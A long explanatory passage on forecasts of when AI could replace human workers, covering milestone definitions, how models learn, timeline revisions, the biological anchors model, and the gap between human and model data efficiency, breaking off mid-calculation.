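# When AI could replace human workers, and how long breakthroughs in sample efficiency and credit assignment take

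## What is being forecast, and why might learning be the obstacle?

Research groups, AI companies and independent writers have forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to replace human workers. Their forecasts mostly concern large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then write, reason, write code and operate software on request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known ones. The forecasts differ widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

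Much of this disagreement is about learning. A person who starts a job gets some instruction, makes mistakes, hears about them and is usually worth the salary within months. LLMs need far more examples than a person does to reach the same skill, and they learn poorly when feedback is rare or arrives long after the work it concerns. If those weaknesses keep AI out of ordinary jobs, the date when AI will replace workers depends partly on when somebody fixes the weaknesses. But some forecasters only seem to disagree, because they use the same words for different events.

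### Tasks, jobs, experts and employees

*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) reports that AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that respondents pictured something quite different when they read "occupation", or that the wording swayed them.

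In its least demanding sense, "replacing workers" means performing tasks. Someone gives the system a defined piece of work and gets back an acceptable result. Current systems do some tasks extremely well. OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but it cannot work as podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's video editor, as Patel (2026) complained in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*.

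A *drop-in remote worker* is an AI system that an employer could give a computer-based job to as it would a new employee, without redesigning the work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the phrase in an essay that Axios (2024) summarised in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*. To show how a job differs from its tasks, Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recounts a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (an immune cell) or only resembled one. The AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel replies that the laboratory would need one training pipeline for its own way of preparing slides and another for each further small chore, and that this would never be worthwhile.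 A human assistant can do all of these tasks without a custom training pipeline.

Outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks is an even higher bar. Most employees are not top experts, and a firm could replace a competent bookkeeper with a machine that is only competent. People use the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for abilities around these levels, but definitions differ. OpenAI's covers "most economically valuable work" and Wikipedia's covers "virtually all cognitive tasks", as Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, noted in a discussion of whether AGI had already arrived.

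Whether these abilities put people out of work also depends on whether employers adopt the system, whether enough chips exist to run the copies and whether the law allows it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separated capability from these conditions when it turned Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" into testable terms. It took the prediction to mean AI that could automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though there might be computing capacity for only a fraction of them at once (it guessed more than a quarter of such work in America), and regulation could still prevent it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, likewise separates the time until a capability exists from the time until it changes anything in the physical world.

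People disagree about how long adoption would take. Patel regards talk of slow adoption as an excuse for missing capability. Firms hire strangers all the time, Patel argues, and an AI that could do the job would be easier to hire because it could read the company's whole message archive in minutes. That seems right for an AI that could directly replace a worker, but it is less convincing for one that does many tasks well only after the firm has reorganised around it. In that case, slow adoption and missing capability are hard to tell apart.

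### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project largely avoids the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones. To define when an AI reaches each one, the project imagines placing that AI in the present day and compares it with today's staff and jobs, even if AI has changed both by then. In these definitions, "compute" means computing power, and "research taste" means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

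| Milestone | Ability | Test | Compute allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Fully automates the coding work of a project to build AGI | With all human coders gone, the project goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI | 5% of the project's supply |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Fully automates AI research and development | Research taste is as good as if the project had only human researchers, each as skilled as the top one; the system also passes the AC test | 1% of the company's supply, besides the 5% for coding |
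| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US | It need not do all of them at once, but must manage any 10% on half of the country's AI-relevant compute |

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) restate two of these milestones more bluntly. An Automated Coder exists once the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The milestone forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

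The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher both do the work of an AI company. Neither definition implies that the system could keep a hotel chain's accounts, so an AI company could dismiss its own researchers while accountants elsewhere carried on as before. The automated researchers would affect other jobs through what they went on to invent. TED-AI does cover remote jobs in general. It requires more skill than a drop-in remote worker would need, but less ability to fit into a particular job, because three months and a technology company's resources leave room for a good deal of job-specific training. Patel thinks an ordinary employer could not afford that training for each small chore.

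### How developers make a model and how people use it

An LLM is a network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights start out random, training adjusts them, and the model's knowledge is in effect a snapshot of their current values, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) of text and other data. It predicts each next token, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely.

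*Reinforcement learning* (RL) comes afterwards. Developers give the model tasks, often ones where a program can check the result, such as writing code that must pass tests. The model makes many complete attempts, called rollouts. GRPO, a widely used method, takes hundreds to thousands of them per task, according to Patel in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody shows the model the right answer at this stage, so it must already have some chance of finding it. For this reason, companies also pay experts in many fields to write worked examples. Developers also use human ratings to adjust how the model behaves.

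Then the company releases the model and freezes the weights. Corrections from users do not change them. The model can still use a correction for as long as it stays in the context window, the text the model can take into account at once, which in several products now holds one to two million tokens. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020. When the window fills up, the model can condense the session into a summary or save notes to reread later. The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* observes that newer models use such notes more sensibly than older ones. Some information is still lost. Patel (2025) found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would often undo a hard-won improvement after condensing a session, because the summary left out the reason for it.

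The weights therefore change during pretraining, reinforcement learning and any further training a developer or customer pays for, but not during ordinary use. One reason companies don't simply keep training a model is that new training tends to overwrite what the weights already encode, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

### What a new analyst does

Suppose a firm hires an analyst to prepare its monthly revenue report. In the first month, her manager corrects her twice: refunds belong to the month of the original sale, and the Lisbon office sends its figures net of tax. She never gets either wrong again, and when she later takes over the quarterly forecast, she applies both corrections without being reminded.

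*Sample efficiency* is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. The analyst needed two corrections. Training a skill into a model's weights takes far more. Patel says each skill, such as polishing Word documents, takes hundreds of experts or more to write examples and marking schemes. But the same model may well follow the rule about refunds after reading it once, as long as the rule stays in the context window. Sample efficiency during training therefore differs from sample efficiency within a session, and people who argue about whether AI "learns slowly" often mean different ones.

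*Compute efficiency* is how little computation a training method needs to reach a given level of skill. For the analyst, the closest equivalent is how long she has to think. Whether she grasps the point about refunds in a minute or over a weekend, she learns it from the same two corrections. A laboratory that trains an equally good model on the same text with half the computation has improved compute efficiency but not sample efficiency. There can even be a trade-off between the two. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Patel, noted that learning from very few examples might need a great deal of computation for each one.

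*Credit assignment* means deciding which of many earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result. Suppose an analyst eight months into her job receives a larger bonus than she expected. She has produced dozens of reports, sat through many meetings and, in the spring, written a memo warning that a big customer was paying late. To work out what earned the bonus, she can remember why she did what she did, draw on some idea of what managers reward, and ask. Training a neural network raises the same problem, because it has to determine which of the network's internal parameters, or weights, to change and in which direction. But a model in reinforcement learning often gets only a single reward at the end of a long rollout. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that for the longest chains of reasoning this may yield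 less than one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question) per 10,000 tokens.

Developers can make up for this in coding by running the same task a thousand times and comparing the attempts, but the firm cannot rerun its financial year without the memo. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel makes this point about building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election, where the outcome may take months or years and nobody can replay events to isolate what worked.

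*Continual learning* is lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without the loss of earlier skills. By her second year, the analyst does the revenue report almost without thinking, has also taken on the budget, and still remembers her statistics from university. An LLM doing the same job might be working well by the afternoon, then start the next morning from its notes. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving the next student written instructions. Some writers, including Patel, define continual learning more narrowly, as updating the model's weights from deployment. Under the broader definition, keeping notes would count if the notes were good enough.

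These abilities overlap but are not the same. A system could learn continually, updating its weights every night, and still need a thousand corrections to learn the rule about refunds. Better credit assignment would directly raise sample efficiency, because a learner that knows which action caused a result learns more from each result.

### The dispute

It is fairly clear that a gap remains between performing impressively on tasks and doing ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that real work is messier than benchmarks suggest, and that the tasks AI can complete are much shorter. It is less clear that learning is the missing ability. A system that learned quickly could still fail at messy work if it misread vague instructions or made too many mistakes. In mid-2025, Greenblatt thought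 that something other than learning on the job was holding AI back on most useful tasks. His example was software engineering, where models were still poor at working on their own. Coding agents then improved faster than the AI Futures Project had expected, as Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. So existing methods have quickly reduced at least one of those other limits.

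The central dispute is whether the limits on learning will also be overcome, and whether they need to be. Patel argued in 2025 that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise, and that he could see no obvious way to fit this into LLMs. On this view, human-like learning requires a breakthrough, and nobody can say when it will come. One reply is that scale makes the breakthrough unnecessary, because training models on millions of checkable tasks will produce general problem-solving skill. Six months of experience in a job may also simply fit into the context window, and wasteful training hardly matters when a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Another reply is that AI research will soon supply what is missing. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project considers continual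 learning and data efficiency the two especially plausible limits of current methods, but he expects data inefficiency to "melt away" once AI has taken over the research. Erdil doubts that this feedback loop will be nearly so strong. In December 2025 Patel found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how learning should be done. But by November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected automated research to bring AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, though he still holds that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive.

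## When do forecasters expect AI that can replace workers, and how have past forecasts fared?

Other forecasters besides Patel brought their dates forward in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues now all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Much of this shift followed an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's AI progress is running at about twice its historical pace, mostly because AI now helps with the research.

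Erdil still forecasts a much later date. According to Patel, Erdil puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert arriving before 2029 at roughly 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

Some of the best-known forecasts with long timelines date from 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast that October that AGI was about a decade away. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that had contributed to the AI Futures Project's early work, compared his view with the project's. Its own forecasters had expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long as the project's staff expected. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, said on the same podcast in November 2025 that AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. The writer Yarrow Bouchard put the chance of AGI by 2032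 below 0.1%.

| Who | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or probability | Assumption about learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher; Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Probably in 2027; 35–65% before 2028 | No learning breakthrough has to come first |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Automated research would quickly produce more capable AI |
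| Dwarkesh Patel | Nov 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 | AI can automate research while still learning poorly |
| Ege Erdil | Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Better AI probably won't speed up research many times over if computing power and data stay fixed |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Dec 2025 | Human-level continual learning | Perhaps another 5–10 years | It will come through gradual improvement |
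| Ilya Sutskever | Nov 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 5–20 years | It needs new ideas about how models generalise |
| Andrej Karpathy | Oct 2025 | AGI | About 10 years | Agents lack continual learning, among other abilities |
| Yarrow Bouchard | 2025 | AGI by 2032 | Below 0.1% | AGI must match human data efficiency, and larger LLMs won't |
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as a person does | Median 2032 | Today's models have no obvious place for such learning |

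### How much depends on learning

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including emailing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds to AI learning on the job as well as a person by 2032. Kokotajlo replied that he expected roughly the same date for the taxes, and that their only serious disagreement was about learning on the job, which he expected by the end of 2028. For that date, he was counting on automated research to speed up such advances.

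In December 2025, Patel expected companies to release something they called continual learning within a year. Human-level ability might then take another 5 to 10 years, he wrote in a passage readers quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. Patel recalls that in early 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He later changed his mind because he saw AI solve famous problems in mathematics, not because he saw models learn better. He concluded that much of AI research consists of similarly well-defined problems, which AI could solve without learning like a person.

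Others think the lack of these abilities would also delay the research. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search and which people mostly lack. He takes LLMs' need for huge amounts of data and their poor performance on truly new problems as signs that they lack these ideas too. Abram Demski, his opponent in the debate, gave about even odds of fast, self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Demski agreed that LLMs had both weaknesses, but thought they needed only the abilities that matter for AI research, since the rest could catch up later. He also said that his median was decades away after talking to Tsvi and single-digit years away after talking to Kokotajlo. Other forecasters are probably swayed in the same way, though few say so.

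Bouchard's figure is so low partly because it uses a definition of AGI that requires learning from as little data as a person needs. An AI that replaced every accountant after reading a million ledgers would not count. The AI Futures Project's milestones have no such condition. Its forecasting model has no separate term for sample efficiency and assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. As Lifland and colleagues explained in August, Lifland suspects that treating data separately would make the forecast dates slightly later, at least if developers can't fully rely on AI-generated data.

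### The AI Futures Project's dates, later and then earlier

In April 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. That was the single most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 at publication, though many readers took the title as the forecast. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The post presented Kokotajlo's record as a reason to listen. In 2021 he had described the next five years of AI largely correctly, although he predicted American limits on chip exports about two years later than they came and a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

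| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Milestone | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Early 2028 | 2030 | Superhuman coder (slightly harder than Automated Coder) | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Automated Coder | AI would speed up research less before it fully automated coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Automated Coder | Coding agents improved faster than expected |
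| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Automated Coder | New methods and evidence on how much AI helps programmers |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | METR's estimate of the acceleration |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model with one that put full coding automation three to five years later. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that Malcolm Murray, who worked on the International AI Safety Report, said many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year after seeing how uneven AI's performance was.

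*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), also from the project, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, more data had raised that estimate of progress to 75% of the scenario's pace.

By then the forecast dates were already moving earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited new models whose time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than the 5.5 months they had estimated before. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to cut this to one year. This second change brought the date forward because he changed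 his judgement of how good AI has to be.

In August the project reduced its reliance on time horizons, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to replacing programmers. The method it now preferred starts from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method takes the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate:

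months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Estimates of current uplift are uncertain. A METR experiment found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because enthusiasts were less willing to take part, while Anthropic's staff estimated their own at 4. Starting from 1.2 delays the result by only about a year, to spring 2029, and starting from 4 brings it forward to autumn 2027. Even large errors in the starting value therefore have a limited effect on the forecast. It depends more on the assumption that uplift keeps doubling until it reaches 20, which could fail if AI lacks the ability to learn.

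The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In the chart that Lifland and colleagues published, Kokotajlo's 80% range in August ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029 but gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would come after 2049.

METR's November estimate implied that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of this happening by then was less than 4%. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved earlier, to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Most of these results draw on the same few months of evidence from one company, so their agreement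 is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters were surprised more because of their own misjudgment than because of anything unexpected in AI, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing such a speed-up.

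The project's dates moved most, in both directions, because of changes in its estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of it. The project lowered that estimate in December 2025, and its dates moved later by years. Eleven months later METR's figure was high, and Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. In the meantime, nobody at the project had found that models needed less data or learned better from delayed feedback. Anyone who thinks those weaknesses will stop AI from replacing workers has little reason to change their own forecast with each revision, unless they also accept that automated researchers would fix those weaknesses.

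### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra made the most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with human abilities (AGI), mainly through comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the brain. She then projected the growth of *effective compute*, the computing power available to developers multiplied by the efficiency of their methods. In her model, effective compute reached the amount needed for AGI around the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own median forecast to 2040.

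Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* went back over the model. The gap between supply and requirement was about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion, and the time needed to close such a gap depends heavily on the yearly growth rate:

years = log₁₀(gap) / log₁₀(yearly growth)

Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson in a 2023 version of the model. In 2025 John Crox checked this against data from the research group Epoch AI and found growth of 10.7-fold a year. A trillion-fold gap takes nearly 22 years to close at the expected rate and less than 12 at the observed one. Davidson's version gave a median of 2043, or 2030 with the corrected numbers.

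Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 3. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than that, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a human-level AI that nobody had yet built. This was a sensible adjustment, but progress turned out to be faster than in the study. Later work showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and is slow on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this parameter than on any other.

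Compute efficiency improved faster than Cotra expected. A forecast can therefore be about twenty years too late even if nobody has made a breakthrough in learning from less data. Cotra had allowed for breakthroughs as a separate kind of progress, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised her model partly because he expected a paradigm change to make it obsolete. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such change has happened so far.

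Cotra's model did include delayed feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that training a brain-sized model would take about H × 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, where H is the "horizon", the time it takes to find out how well an action worked. The horizon is a second for a slot machine and might be ten years for starting a company. Cotra thus assumed that more computation could make up for slow feedback. Lengthening the horizon from a second to a year multiplies the computation required by about 30 million, which takes some seven years to make up even at the observed growth rate. Astral Codex Ten plays down the choice of horizon because Cotra's highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out. But someone who believed that AI could learn a job only from outcomes that take a year to appear would have got a much later date from the same model.

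*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes the view that one bad parameter spoiled Cotra's otherwise good forecast. It argues that the hard part was always estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. That last claim is too strong, because no AGI exists yet to show how much computation it needs. The corrected model's forecast of 2030 is equally untested, because its only support so far is agreement with other forecasts.

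A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure favoured a respectable date, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else to reach it if the algorithmic figure had come out higher. Alexander answered that she had little freedom to adjust her model, because she knew of only one suitable study. The commenter replied that she did have that freedom, since in 2022 she shortened her timelines through about five other changes to the model. Neither side can prove its case, but the exchange is a reason for caution about any model whose output is close to the prevailing opinion of its time.

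### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

Cotra's forecast was too slow, as were most forecasts made since early 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that reading the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

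Forecasts were often far off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in March 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. He correctly expected the methods then driving progress to keep working, but underestimated how far they would go.

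Survey forecasts have also moved earlier. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The median date for the automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. An expert median that can shift by decades in a year is weak evidence about the exact date, although the direction of the shift is somewhat informative.

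A run of forecasts that all underestimated the pace of progress is a reason to expect the next ones to do the same. It is weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests, because their forecasts were all tested over the same 18 months. A single unexpectedly good method can make everyone who didn't foresee it wrong at once, and make the optimists look skilful whether or not they had good reasons. Company leaders also have commercial motives for optimism, and progress will not always be fast enough to prove them right.

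### Why a miss on benchmarks says less about jobs

Forecasting when AI could replace workers requires guessing how fast AI will improve and how good it must become before an employer can do without the person. Benchmarks test only the first guess. Todd's error about FrontierMath shows that he underestimated the rate of improvement, at least in mathematics. It doesn't show how close an AI that scores 94% is to being able to replace an accountant.

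Benchmarks also test the kind of work that AI can practise. Each problem has complete instructions and an answer that someone can check, and doesn't depend on the other problems. Much of a job isn't like this, such as finding out what the manager wanted or remembering in October why the team dropped a supplier in March. If progress depends on clear and plentiful feedback, AI will improve faster on benchmarks than on the rest of the job. Forecasters could then underestimate progress on every benchmark and still expect AI to do the whole job sooner than it will.

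The grading of *AI 2027* showed some sign of this. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Uplift, the measure closest to real work, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of where uplift started. In a reply, the project's side also noted that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Revenue is better evidence than a test score because customers are paying for something useful, but they may be buying a tool for staff they still employ. Naam found that the length of task AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the scenario or benchmark trends implied.

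Forecasts about occupations have sometimes predicted change too early, whereas forecasts about benchmarks have predicted it too late. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to outperform radiologists within about five years and said hospitals should stop training them. Nine years later radiologists were still in demand. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true inside Anthropic and some companies it worked with. But it was not true of code in general by that autumn, and programmers still had to decide what the code should do.

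Few forecasters have given a date for AI that can do whole jobs. Readers of Astral Codex Ten argued over one forecast that gave a 25% chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. Its central scenario then allowed up to ten years for AI to actually take over half of them. Patel's bet is narrower and easier to settle. It is about whether AI can do a small business's taxes by 2028, which involves a week of work across email, websites and forms, with missing documents and uncooperative people.

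## How much more data do AI systems need than people, and what explains the gap?

Forecasters who expect limits on how AI learns to slow its progress usually start with training data. A person becomes fluent and employable after hearing and reading a few hundred million words, while developers train the largest language models on tens of trillions of tokens, a ratio of 100,000 or more. The ratio depends heavily on what one counts, and each explanation for the gap has different implications for how hard it would be to close.

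### Words and tokens

Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, which at 16 waking hours a day comes to about 210 million words by age 18. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated rough bounds. A child in a talkative environment hears about a million words a month, and a child who hears little speech gets about a tenth of that. Someone who also reads two or three books a week might reach 400 million words by age 20.

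*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists training sets of about 15 to 40 trillion tokens for leading open models. The table divides 40 trillion by several estimates of what a person takes in.

| Learner | Words heard or read | Model's tokens per human word |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 6.7 million |
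| 20-year-old who hears little speech and does not read | 30 million | 1.3 million |
| 12-year-old | 100 million | 400,000 |
| 18-year-old, by Patel's estimate | 200 million | 200,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 100,000 |

Tokens are often shorter than words, so these ratios are too high, perhaps by a factor of two. A bigger problem is that models and people end up with different skills. A frontier model has absorbed medicine, tax law and dozens of languages, which no 18-year-old has. For writing fluent English, GPT-3 is a fairer comparison. It had about 500 billion tokens of training text, 2,500 times Patel's figure for a person.

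That is still a large gap, and models trained on as much language as a person hears don't match people's abilities. Frank wrote in 2023 that such models could at best produce incoherent autocompletion and could not learn a new task from instructions. Even a child who has heard relatively little language can learn the rules of a new board game.

### Miles

A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. According to the LessWrong post, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with the company's supervised self-driving software. Those distances are about 330,000 and 17 million times what the teenager drives in practice.

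But the teenager has also spent sixteen years seeing, moving and judging distances. If all of those waking hours, about 93,000, count as training, the ratio falls to roughly 70 for Waymo and 3,600 for Tesla. Patel also allows for this experience and says the gap is still at least three to four orders of magnitude. Tesla's mileage fits that estimate, but Waymo's fits only if the billions of miles it has driven in simulation are included.

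Mileage is a poor measure of training data because much of it is uneventful, and a company that runs a taxi service collects miles whether or not it needs them for training. The companies also want their systems to drive much better than a teenager with 20 hours of practice. The driving example supports the claim that machines need more experience than people, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the gap to within a factor of a thousand.

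### Children learn words faster as they go

A single ratio also doesn't show how the amount of data needed to learn changes over time. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) measured this for vocabulary, using checklists on which parents had marked the words their children say. The checklists covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in three American English datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. Each child had at least three checklists, because one alone cannot show whether a child's learning is speeding up.

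Frank's model treats each word as a bucket that fills a little whenever the child hears the word. Some words have bigger buckets than others. The odds that a child says a given word then grow as a power of the child's age:

odds of saying the word ∝ age^κ

If every drop is the same size, κ equals 1 and the odds double when the child's age doubles. A higher κ means later drops are bigger. Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. Even at 10.6, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. The equal-drop version fitted badly and implied that children would not learn many of their early words until adolescence. Frank gives the example of a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, and a preschooler who hears "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeats it the next day.

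He then trained small GPT-2-type language models on transcripts of conversations with English-speaking children. He trained ten models on each of 18 amounts of data, ranging from half a million words to 24 million, about what a three-year-old has heard. The models' equivalent of κ clustered around 1. Their *proportional return*, the rate at which extra data removes the error that is still avoidable, stayed constant at about 0.32, so each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the remaining avoidable error. In children, the proportional return rose with age.

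The two measurements are not quite alike, because Frank scored the children on whether they said a word and the models on how well they predicted it. A more serious problem is that the children's curve is plotted against age, and a child's memory and processing speed improve with age for reasons that may have little to do with the words heard. Frank considers these improvements a possible cause of the acceleration, along with "learning to learn", in which children use the language they know to work out what new words mean. He cannot separate the two with a statistical fit.

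The study is evidence against the idea that children learn quickly because adults use helpful wording when speaking to them, since the models trained on the same speech and their learning did not accelerate. However, the models took no part in the conversations and could not ask questions or look where someone was pointing. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on individual children's input, attributes the gap to several likely causes, including the models' architecture, how developers train them and the kind of data they get.

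If the acceleration is real, people's advantage over AI grows as they learn and is largest for the skills they acquire last. That would matter a good deal for work, since employers mostly hire adults.

### The senses

Children do not learn language from words alone. They also see, hear, touch and move, and by some counts this gives them more data than any language model gets. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much visual data as there was text in a large training set. The LessWrong post corrects several of his inputs. With about a million nerve fibres per eye, 10 bits per second per fibre and a small allowance for what the second eye adds, the sum for the first 12 years is:

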